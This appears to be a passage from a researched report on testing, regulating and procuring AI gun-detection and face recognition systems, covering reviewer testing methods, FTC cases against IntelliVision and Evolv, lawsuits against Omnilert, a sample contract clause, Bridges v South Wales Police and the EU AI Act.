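A buyer already has many false alerts from real use to study. If independent checkers relabel a random sample of 149 and find that the reviewers correctly rejected all of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that the reviewers forward fewer than 2% of false alerts. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 false alerts, all correctly rejected, which is most of a year's alerts in the example district. Easy cases can make reviewers look better than they are on hard ones, so the buyer should report results separately for the objects that most resemble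 a gun.

Real guns are too rare to test whether reviewers forward them, so the tester has to insert clips of guns among the alerts. The sample sizes are the same as for software. A reviewer team that forwards all of 59 inserted clips, or at least 203 of 208, supports a claim of 95%. The clips should show many different cameras, actors and weapons, because reviewers will recognise a clip they have seen before.

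Inserting so many test guns will probably make the reviewers miss fewer guns than they would in normal work, because guns will appear more often. If the district adds 208 test guns to a year's alerts, about one alert in 17 will show a gun instead of one in 770. The tester can check for this effect by varying the frequency, for example by inserting one test gun per 20 alerts for some weeks and one per 500 for others. If the reviewers miss 5% at the higher frequency and 15% at the lower, about 140 test guns at each frequency would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

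At one gun per 500 alerts, a test with 140 guns needs 70,000 alerts, which would take the example district about 20 years to collect. Only a vendor that reviews alerts for many customers can run that part of the test. ZeroEyes, VOLT AI and other companies with their own reviewers are well placed to do it and could publish the results. The district's own result, from a test in which guns appear more often, is best read as an upper limit on how well its reviewers will do.

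If the effect is large, the buyer can benefit from it by keeping the test alerts in place permanently, so that guns are less rare in the review queue. This takes some reviewing time, but it also gives the buyer a continuous measure of the reviewers' performance.

The log should record when each alert appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer made a decision. If the reviewer decided in less time than the clip lasts, they didn't watch all of it. Comparing error rates for quick and slow decisions, and for quiet and busy shifts, shows whether the staffing is adequate. The vendor's advertised response time should come from the same alerts as its error rates. Otherwise, the vendor could advertise the three seconds its reviewers take on easy alerts alongside the accuracy they reach when they take thirty seconds.

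If the vendor supplies the reviewers, a school can't easily insert clips into their queue. It can instead warn the police, but not the reviewers, and have an actor walk past a camera with a replica gun while the building is empty. This tests the software and the reviewers together, so if no alert arrives, the school needs the vendor's logs to find out which of them missed the gun.

### Choosing the reviewers

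A reviewer's job title is a poor substitute for a test. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching faces, although individual officers scored anywhere from 57% to 95%. A team average would hide the officer at 57%, who may be working alone on the night shift. ZeroEyes uses police and military veterans, which may be a good policy, but their experience doesn't show how often they mistake a phone for a gun in a three-second clip.

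Some people are much better than others at comparing faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a test based on candidate lists in which seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76%, forensic face examiners 69% and students 46%. Even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the lists wrong, so choosing reviewers by ability helps but doesn't make a match safe to act on by itself.

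Asking people how good they are doesn't work well either. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, participants' estimates of their own accuracy were only weakly related to their scores, and their general trust in AI wasn't clearly related to how well they used the system. The people who did best alone also gained the most from the system's advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) likewise found that people who did well with an algorithm's help tended to be good at matching faces without it. Trust in automation rose after people had used the system, which is a reason to repeat the test after reviewers have spent some months in the job.

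### Choosing what reviewers see

Testers can use the same recordings to compare different screens. Mueller and colleagues found that a similarity score reduced the bias towards "match", but Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from adding a score to the verdict. Scores can also mislead people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber beside three men whom a face recognition program had supposedly found. They randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and people rated whichever man had the 98 as looking most like the robber.

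The scores did not change whom people picked, since each man got about a third of the choices. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 people picked one of the three men, although the researchers had chosen them as presumably innocent lookalikes. Only 37 correctly answered that none of them was the robber. In a second task, people most often picked whichever man was described in an invented note as having committed similar crimes before.

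The note about past crimes is easier to fix, because a reviewer can compare the faces first and see the criminal record afterwards, when it may matter for the officer's safety. Whether to show the score is less clear. Mueller's participants saw truthful scores for one pair at a time, while Stewart and Kukucka's saw random scores for three candidates at once, so their results don't contradict each other. A force could reasonably show the score for single live matches and hide it on candidate lists, then test both choices with its own operators.

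A third option is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the system's verdict and then combine the two judgments. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which such combinations were more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. For gun alerts, this would mean removing the red box and mixing in clips that raised no alert, which would take more of the reviewers' time. The method is more practical for a retrospective face search, where a few minutes' delay seldom matters, than for a possible gunman.

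### Following a cancellation to the last recipient

A test at Kenwood would have needed to continue after the reviewers cancelled the alert. The tester should send a false alert through the normal channels, let the reviewers reject it, and then record when each recipient saw the alert, when they saw the cancellation and what they did in between. Some drills should take place in the evening, when staff are away from their desks and the usual police contact is off duty.

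The police need to know about the drill, and the tester should place someone with the dispatcher to intercept any call. Such a call is also one of the most useful results, because if a principal reports an alert that the safety staff have already cancelled, the tester can see whether the dispatcher has any way of finding that out.

Drills can find only common faults. Twenty drills with 15 recipients produce 300 notifications. Even if nobody acts wrongly on any of them, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or about 520 mistaken responses a year in the example district. A buyer therefore shouldn't rely on drills alone where a design change would remove the problem. If the alert page had displayed the word "cancelled" across the image as soon as the safety staff rejected the alert, anyone who enlarged the student's hand after that could hardly have missed it. Sending alerts to principals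 only after the safety staff confirm them would have prevented the call, but it would also delay warning the school about a real gun by a minute or two.

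## What regulators and courts do about unsupported claims

US law requires a company to have evidence for an objective claim about its product before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could prove it wrong, as with "detects all weapons". Vague praise such as "world-class" needs no support. A school that tests its cameras and drills its staff is therefore checking claims the vendor should already have checked.

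The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an unsupported advertising claim as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, an approach it set out in a 1984 policy statement. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy without testing its software violates Section 5 even if a later test finds 99%. How much evidence the vendor needs depends partly on what experts would expect and how much harm a false claim could do, so a gun detector should need more than a doorbell camera.

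A vendor still needs evidence when its claim is vague. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) cites the 1984 policy for the principle that a seller must have evidence for every reasonable reading of its words. A school could take "99% accurate" to mean that the software detects 99% of guns or that 99% of its alerts are correct, so the vendor would need evidence for both.

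### IntelliVision

IntelliVision sells face recognition software to manufacturers and large customers. Its parent company builds the software into home security panels that recognise a resident's face. Recognising a resident is easier than searching a crowd for people on a watchlist, but the advertising made the same kinds of promises as Facewatch's and Clearview's. The FTC's *Complaint* describes what the agency says those promises were based on.

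| Claim | Evidence, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | IntelliVision sent algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. As of December 2023, none ranked in the top 100 for avoiding misses |
| Zero gender or racial bias | The company had no tests supporting this, and NIST's results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth |
| Trained on millions of faces | Pictures of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those pictures |
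| A photo or video cannot fool the system | Some testing, but too little for an unqualified promise, and no comparison between demographic groups |

NIST's public results were the main evidence refuting the first claim, which was about the software's rank, but they don't show that the software performed poorly. Iris ID's algorithm, for example, ranked 112th in one NIST category while missing only about 1% of true matches.

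The training claim shows how a vendor can inflate a number. IntelliVision could reach a million images by making ten altered copies of one picture from each of 100,000 people. Altered copies can teach software to handle odd angles and poor light, but they are much less useful for teaching it to tell new people apart.

The bias claim was the hardest to judge because people disagree about what bias means. Ferguson, who voted for the case, wrote that unequal error rates are only one possible definition, and that others might look at the developers' intentions or diligence. But IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant, and a reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, so the company needed evidence that its error rates were equal. On this reasoning, a vendor can use a narrower definition if it states that definition in the advertisement.

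The FTC's charges against IntelliVision remain allegations. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and its *Decision and Order* records that IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the charges. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 after receiving no public comments. The order dates from 8 January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

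### What IntelliVision must now have on file

The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about the accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias of its face recognition unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" that supports them. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate.

The company must also document every such test. Its file has to include:

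- the dates and results of all the tests, and the method;
- the source and number of the images, and of the different people in them;
- any technique used to alter the images, for example to imitate other angles or lighting;
- any information collected on the demographics and skin tone of the people pictured;
- anything that qualifies, calls into question or contradicts the results.

Counting people separately from images matters because many photographs of a few people provide much less evidence than the same number of photographs of different people. The last item is the most valuable because a vendor that advertised only its best test would still have to keep the others, and the FTC could request them.

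The order has large gaps, though. It does not set a minimum sample size, require outside testing or require IntelliVision to publish anything, so a customer who wants to see the file still has to ask for it.

### Evolv

The FTC's case against Evolv concerned walk-through scanners, the product New York police tested in the subway. When the FTC announced the case in November 2024, Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half its business.

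According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. It also claimed that they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms and 70% lower labour costs. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and raised alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student reportedly carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it.

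School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo's account of the court filing. The FTC didn't specify in its announcement how the rate was calculated, but it is most likely the share of people scanned. Hardly any students carry weapons, so the scanner would have to be remarkably precise for only half its alarms to be false. In a school of 1,000 students, a 50% rate per person would mean wrongly stopping about 500 of them every morning.

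The stabbing and the false alarms both reflect the threshold trade-off. Evolv advertised the detection of a sensitive scanner and the convenience of a lenient one, but the FTC alleged that no single setting delivered both. In 2023, Evolv introduced another sensitive setting to catch more knives, but said it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might need extra staff.

A school district in Rockford, Illinois, gave NBC Chicago figures consistent with the allegation about false alarms. The district had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops and similar items. The figures don't show how many knives the scanners missed.

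A second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint's second count, which is about a test report. Evolv promoted a study by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A school that checked only who produced the report would have found a respectable research centre and missed Evolv's alleged involvement.

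Under the settlement, Evolv may not misrepresent its detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results. It also had to tell certain schools that they could cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023.

### Could the FTC let schools out of their contracts?

All five commissioners voted for the Evolv settlement, but two of them disagreed in writing over the right to cancel. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this section doesn't allow the agency to recover money.

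In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the FTC's complaint against Evolv but thought the agency lacked the power to let schools cancel their contracts. She argued that the order in effect rewrote Evolv's multi-year contracts, which had no cancellation right, and that releasing schools from future payments was close to a refund. In her view, Congress expressly allowed the FTC to seek contract changes under section 19(b) but left that power out of section 13(b), which the FTC used in this case.

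Ferguson thought the schools' right to cancel was lawful, though at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. If Evolv won the contracts by deception, holding schools to them continues the deception, and a court can forbid that. The order provides only forward-looking relief, so Evolv keeps the payments it has already received. For example, a school that signed a four-year contract in July 2022 and cancelled in January 2025 would avoid the last 18 months of payments but recover nothing for the first 30.

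Holyoak replied with the example of a car dealer who deceives a customer into buying an extended warranty. Under Ferguson's reasoning, the FTC could undo that purchase with an injunction, and Holyoak doubted that the Supreme Court would agree. Evolv had accepted the settlement, so no contested hearing tested the two arguments. If Holyoak is right, a vendor that refuses to settle could hold its customers to their contracts even after the FTC proves deception under Section 13(b).

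Schools may have their own remedy. Ferguson notes that under ordinary contract law, a buyer that signed because of a material misrepresentation may cancel the contract and get its money back. But the school would have to prove the misrepresentation, and a settlement without findings doesn't prove it.

### Rite Aid and the duties of a user

Organisations that use face recognition have duties too, even if they make no claims about it. In a settlement first announced in December 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers in hundreds of shops.

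In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC relied on the part of Section 5 that bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The complaint alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, let poor-quality pictures onto its watchlist, trained staff inadequately and did not track how often alerts were wrong.

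Each of those failures corresponds to a check a shop can carry out. A retailer that relies on a vendor's 99.9% claim and never counts its own false alerts takes a legal risk as well as a practical one. Rite Aid also settled the charges against it, so no court decided how much testing would have been enough.

### Whether the orders still stand

The federal court in Massachusetts docketed the Evolv order on 5 December 2024 (FTC, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). The FTC's case page for Evolv listed no later changes as of September 2026, and its page for IntelliVision listed none as of January 2026. The IntelliVision order lasts 20 years, until January 2045. The Rite Aid ban now has little practical effect because the company closed its last shops in October 2025.

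The FTC can end an order early, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing software, saying the order burdened innovation. That case was about a tool people could use to write fake reviews, so it is a weak guide to what will happen to orders about false accuracy claims.

The FTC brought a similar accuracy case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the software 53% accurate on general writing, because the developers had trained it mainly on academic text. A gun detector has the same problem if it works well on the vendor's footage but badly in a school corridor.

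Mark Conway, a Baltimore city councilman, told a hearing on Evolv and Omnilert in January 2026 that agencies such as the FTC "have been hollowed out", according to The Kansas City Defender. That seems too strong, since the FTC brought the Workado case under Ferguson, who became chair in January 2025. But none of these cases involved software that looks for guns on camera, and schools that buy such software have had to rely on the courts.

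### Allen v. Omnilert

On 17 November 2026, four current and former students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials over the police response to a cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School near Baltimore. They filed in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. *Omnilert Litigation*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, presents the students' side because the committee's lawyers represent them.

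The students accuse Omnilert of negligence in providing its gun-detection service. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, and that school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) also lists claims of false arrest and false imprisonment.

According to the complaint, Omnilert's own human reviewers looked at the alert first, missed the error and forwarded it. The school district's published timeline starts with Omnilert's alert and includes only the officials who cancelled it. If this allegation is true, the error got past Omnilert's human check before district officials caught it, and the court may have to consider how Omnilert trained and tested its reviewers.

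Other allegations go further than the official findings. The complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) alleges that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a procedure, and its safety staff followed it within two minutes. Maryland's inspector general for education found weak training and no attendance records, which supports a narrower criticism of how well the district prepared its principals.

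Omnilert apologised to the students and said the incident "should not have happened". It defended its practice of having people review doubtful objects, and added that everyone who received the alert was told it had been cancelled. The school district, which had earlier promised annual retraining, declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Omnilert's reply suggests that it can argue that events after the software's mistake caused the harm to the students. The alert was correctly cancelled, but a principal decided to report it anyway, and the handcuffing followed. The students may have a stronger argument in the inspector general's finding that a person zooming in on the picture could overlook the cancellation text. A product that flags doubtful objects will mistakenly flag some crisp packets, but it can make the cancellation easy to see.

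Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that, according to the complaint, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," after the searches found nothing. At least one officer therefore seems to have known about the system, although the officers had not seen the cancellation. The court may want to know when that officer made the connection.

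The students are seeking damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The order could prevent a repeat of that evening even if no one measures how often the software is wrong. The Banner reports that the district's three-year, $2.6 million contract ends in 2027, so the order may come too late to affect this system.

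### A second lawsuit over a missed gun

Antonyous Henin, a survivor of the Antioch High School shooting, sued Omnilert in Nashville on 1 May 2026. His case is closer to the FTC's rule because he challenges the advertising directly. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that Henin alleges defective design, failure to warn of known limitations, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law, under which he seeks triple damages. He also accuses the installer, System Integrations, of negligently positioning and configuring the cameras.

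Omnilert had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". It could dismiss the reliability claim as vague praise, but the detection claim is a factual statement about what the product does. After the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and added a warning about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call these changes an admission, but courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of liability, since companies might otherwise avoid making them. Henin will probably also have to show how promises made to a school district led to his own injury.

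One of the two lawsuits is over a false alert and the other is over a missed gun. Raising Omnilert's detection threshold would reduce false alerts but cause the software to miss more guns. No setting removes both risks, though the company can tell customers how often each error occurs at the setting they use. That would help it respond to Henin's claim that it failed to warn schools about the software's limits.

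### What enforcement achieves

Enforcement is slow. The FTC acted against Evolv two years after the stabbing, and 17 to 32 months after the schools that gained a right to cancel had signed their contracts. IntelliVision's claims had been on its website since late 2018, about six years before the complaint.

Legal action produces little new information about accuracy. In the IntelliVision case, the FTC used results that NIST had already published. The Evolv settlement includes no figure for the share of guns or knives the scanners detect. A trial might force Omnilert to disclose its test data, but most civil cases settle first, often on confidential terms.

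The financial deterrent is weak for a first offence. Neither IntelliVision nor Evolv paid a fine. IntelliVision now risks a civil penalty for each violation of its order, and the maximum was $51,744 when the FTC announced the case in December 2024. A competitor making the same claims doesn't face that penalty until it is under its own order.

Under the substantiation rule, the FTC can win without proving how accurate a product is. It only has to show that the vendor lacked adequate evidence for its claim when it published it. This helps with gun detectors because, without a public test, it would be difficult to prove that a vendor's 99% accuracy figure is false.

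A buyer can apply the same reasoning without a regulator. SoundThinking advertises ShotSpotter as 97% accurate, and a police chief could reasonably take that to mean 97% of its alerts are for gunfire. The company's audit only shows how few errors its customers reported. The FTC has not made this argument against SoundThinking, but a city could make it by asking the company for evidence that 97% of alerts are for gunfire.

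The list of documents in the IntelliVision order is also a good basis for a request to any vendor, especially its requirement for results that contradict the claim. The FTC wrote the list for face recognition, so a school buying gun detection would need to add the software version, the threshold, the camera conditions and the number of false alerts per camera per day, before and after human review.

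## Procurement rules that would prevent overclaiming

A school has the most power over a vendor just before it signs the contract. Until then, it can insist on test records, a trial and a refund clause in case the system does worse than promised. After signing, it depends largely on the vendor's goodwill or on a court.

Many buyers don't use that power. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that Baltimore's school board approved Evolv scanners for 26 high schools in February 2024 as part of a nine-item funding vote, without public input. A city councilman's spokesman later said it "went through like a breeze". The contract was worth $5.5 million, or about $210,000 a school.

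### Contract terms and how vendors could evade them

The most important contract term is a warranty, a promise that gives the buyer a remedy if it proves false. For a gun detector, the warranty should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alert rate on the buyer's cameras. A vendor can weaken it by narrowing the definition of a detectable gun. Based on what Omnilert told Undark, Antioch High School would have received no payment under a warranty limited to guns in view of a covered camera.

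That limit is fair, but the school should know before signing how much of the building it excludes. The contract should list the covered cameras and record that the vendor has inspected and accepted each one, so that the vendor can't later blame their positions. Omnilert now recommends running gun detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. A school like Antioch, which ran it on about a quarter of its cameras, would pay up to four times as much to do this if the fee per camera were fixed.

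An acceptance test lets the buyer withhold payment until the installed system works. A vendor could pass it dishonestly by lowering the alert threshold on the day of the staged events, so that the system detects every replica, and raising it for the weeks when the buyer counts false alerts. The contract should fix one software version and one threshold for the whole test. The buyer should also check for a term that makes acceptance automatic unless it objects within, say, 30 days of installation. If the vendor installs the software in July, the school could lose its right to a test before any pupils return.

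Tying payment to results gives the vendor a reason to keep the system working, but a badly designed penalty can make the system worse. In the invented example of 1,000 clips, moving from the lenient to the strict threshold cut false alerts from 49 to five but missed three more guns. If the contract charged the vendor $10 for each false alert and nothing for a miss, the vendor would save $440 by choosing the strict threshold. The penalty must cover both errors and be large enough to matter. Capping penalties at 5% of a $50,000 annual fee puts only $2,500 at risk, which may be less than the cost of fixing the fault.

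Access to logs lets the buyer check the vendor's figures. A vendor could meet a loosely worded access requirement by sending a monthly summary of the alerts its reviewers passed on, which would leave out the ones they rejected. The buyer therefore needs a countable record of every detection. The logs may include pictures of pupils, so the school should limit who can open them.

If a buyer is free to publish its test results, later buyers can use them. Vendors can block publication with a confidentiality clause, or by delaying approval if the contract gives them a right to approve the text. A right to comment within a fixed time lets a vendor point out mistakes without giving it a veto.

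Requiring a retest after each update prevents vendors from using old results to support claims about new software. A vendor could avoid the test by calling a new model a "configuration change" or a "cloud improvement", so the requirement should cover any change to the model, the threshold or the way people review alerts.

The right to leave without penalty makes the other contract terms credible. Vendors can undermine it with automatic renewals, cancellation fees or several years' payment in advance. Buyers may rarely use even a free exit. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that after its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Evolv had to offer 65 school districts an early exit from their contracts, and five took it. Some of the other 60 were probably satisfied, but others may have had no replacement ready for the scanners, or may not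 have wanted to explain to parents why they were removing them.

### A sample clause

The following terms are for a school with 100 cameras that pays $50,000 a year. The numbers are invented.

> 1. The Vendor has inspected and accepted the 100 cameras in Schedule A. On those cameras, the Service will alert the School within ten seconds to at least 95% of Events. An Event is a person holding a firearm or full-size replica in view for at least five seconds, with the weapon filling at least 0.1% of the frame and light of at least 100 lux. False alerts will not exceed 0.05 per camera per school day before human review, or 0.001 after it. Two assessors whom the Vendor does not pay will decide which alerts are false.
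> 2. The School owes nothing until the Service passes an acceptance test. To pass, it must report at least 203 of 208 staged Events. Over 30 school days, with the same version and threshold, it must send no more than 125 false alerts to the reviewers and no more than three to the School. The Vendor may repeat a failed test once, with new Events.
> 3. The fee is $12,500 a quarter, payable in arrears. Each quarter the School may stage 30 Events without warning the Vendor. The fee for that quarter falls by $6,250 if the Service reports fewer than 27, and by $6,250 if false alerts exceed either limit in paragraph 1.
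> 4. Within five working days of a request, the Vendor will supply a record of every detection, including those its reviewers rejected. The record will give the time, camera, score, threshold, software version and reviewer's decision. The Vendor will keep it for 24 months.
> 5. The School may publish any test result or count of alerts. It will send the Vendor a copy 14 days beforehand and attach any comment the Vendor makes.
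> 6. The Vendor will give ten days' notice of any change to the model, the threshold or the review procedure. The School may replay its recorded Events through the new version and refuse the change if the Service detects fewer of them.
> 7. If the Service fails two quarterly checks within 12 months, or the Vendor breaches paragraph 4, 5 or 6, the School may end the contract on 30 days' notice. It will pay no cancellation fee and will owe nothing for the failed quarters.

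The quarterly check is much smaller than the acceptance test because it only has to detect a serious decline. A service fails if it detects fewer than 27 of 30 events. If results are independent, a service that still detects 98% of events will fail less than 1% of the time, and one that has dropped to 80% will fail almost 90% of the time. A service at 95% would fail about one check in 16, so the contract allows one failure before the school can leave.

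A vendor may raise its price to cover the risk of losing fees. A school that compares bids with and without these terms can get some idea of how much the vendor trusts its own figures, because a confident vendor should charge little extra to guarantee them.

### Bridges and the vendor's secret data

Public bodies in Britain can't leave all of this to negotiation, because the public sector equality duty requires them to consider whether a policy might discriminate. *Bridges v South Wales Police* is the leading case on how that duty applies to surveillance software.

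South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who had been near the cameras twice, challenged the force in court. He lost at first but won on three of five grounds on appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). The judges found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist, that the data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

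The appeal court did not find that the software was biased, and noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. The lower court had treated that lack of evidence as a reason to reject the claim. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies look for evidence they don't yet have.

The police offered three reasons why they had done enough. *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) explains why each failed. The first was that an officer reviews each match. The court replied that a human check doesn't gather information about bias, and that people make mistakes too.

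The force had also analysed its own alerts and found that 82% of those for women were false, compared with 66% for men. It blamed the gap on two women on the watchlist with common features. The court said the force needed to consider everyone scanned as well as the alerts. For example, suppose the software raised 50 alerts for men and 40 for women, and 33 in each group were false, which gives about the same percentages. If the cameras scanned 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the false alert rate was 0.33% for both groups. If they scanned 10,000 men but only 5,000 women, the women's rate was twice the men's. The force couldn't tell whether its own rates differed, because the software deleted the faces that didn't match.

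The last reason was that the police had relied on the manufacturer's assurances about its training data. A senior employee of the manufacturer testified that the data held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but refused to give details because they were commercially confidential. The judges held that the police could not fulfil their duty by relying on such assurances. A vendor may keep these details confidential, but a public body that buys the product must then check it another way.

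A tester can measure unequal error rates without seeing the training data, by running the finished software on people whose identities are known. The National Physical Laboratory did this with Cognitec's, Idemia's and Corsight's algorithms. Bridges's expert had said that nobody could assess the software for bias without examining its training data, which is true if the aim is to explain where a bias comes from. Commercial confidentiality is therefore a weak excuse for not testing a product that the vendor lets the buyer run.

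Courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a Canadian case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government should have investigated a credible risk of cultural bias in tools for predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. In a Dutch case about software for detecting benefit fraud, the court couldn't judge how serious the risk of discrimination was because of the government's secrecy, and it counted that uncertainty against the government.

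The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit said in *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) that it expected *Bridges* to have significant consequences for public bodies that use algorithms. But the ruling doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum sample size. The equality duty concerns discrimination, so it wouldn't stop a force from buying software that is equally inaccurate for everyone. The duty also generally doesn't apply to a shop that buys from Facewatch, because the shop is not a public authority.

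### Testing the bids

When the Home Office chose Idemia's software for a new national face-matching service, it held an open competition and judged bidders partly on how well their algorithms performed in its own test environment, according to a summary of the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation. The laboratory then tested the chosen algorithm separately. The Home Office said it would use the results, with other evidence, to recommend operating settings and would monitor the service in use.

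Testing bidders' algorithms on the buyer's system largely removes the problem of vendors choosing the figures they advertise. The buyer tests every algorithm on the same images, so a company that ranks first on mugshots gains no advantage from that ranking if the test uses blurred doorbell stills. The method works best if the images resemble those the police will search with. The buyer also needs a rule requiring vendors to deliver the version they submitted, because an updated algorithm may behave differently.

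A buyer that wants to reject unfair software should measure demographic differences before it announces the winner. The Home Office selected its software using its own test, then used the laboratory's test to understand what it had selected. By then it had less reason to welcome bad results than it would have had while several bidders were still competing.

Even a careful buyer can overclaim. The laboratory's summary reports that Idemia's software has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described a new, independently tested algorithm for retrospective searches, due for rollout from 2027, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". If that algorithm is Idemia's, the announcement left out the condition about settings, although the laboratory had found demographic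 differences at other settings. A rule against overclaiming should therefore apply to public bodies as well as their suppliers.

### Britain's planned watchdog

In the same announcement, on 4 November 2026, the government said it will create an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using them. Police technology will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The government also promised a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses, including shops.

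None of these plans is law yet. The Home Office "intends to introduce" the framework, according to *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a consultation that closed in February. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to lay the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster supports the plans but asks who will decide whether a particular technology works, how national technical standards will emerge and how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses. The answers will determine whether the law prevents overclaiming. The announcement requires testing for bias but doesn't mention a test of overall accuracy or a duty to publish results. A vendor could satisfy a narrow version of the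 rule and still advertise "99.9% accurate" without saying what the figure measures.

The government also wants the planned National Police Service to buy technology centrally. On 25 November, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology that will examine this plan (*New inquiry*, 2026). A single national buyer could afford much better tests than dozens of separate forces, and vendors could hardly refuse its terms, but a mistake would affect every force. The committee notes that an attempt to modernise the Police National Database was abandoned for failing to meet standards of time, cost and quality.

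### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to disclose accuracy, though they don't apply yet. The Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification, which includes searching a crowd for faces, as high-risk. The Act prohibits live use by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

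The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also state the accuracy the provider has tested and the buyer can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. *Recital 74* (Mishcon de Reya), an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, urges providers to avoid misleading statements when they present this information.

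A company that advertised 99.87% accuracy would therefore have to state what the figure measures and which conditions would lower it. That would make the claim much easier to check, but the company could still choose a flattering metric. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that useful general criteria are hard to write for such varied products. It proposes a general principle for judging accuracy, with more detailed guidance for particular areas.

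Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act also requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong labels misled people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment despite a warning to ignore them.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, under which the user may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The second check adds little if the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's answer. Another recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that one of the two may be the system's operator and that automatic logs may be enough to record the checks. A buyer should use those logs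 to confirm that the second reviewer did not simply approve the match seconds after the first.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore be able to act on a match after one person has reviewed it, while a supermarket could need two reviewers for the same match.

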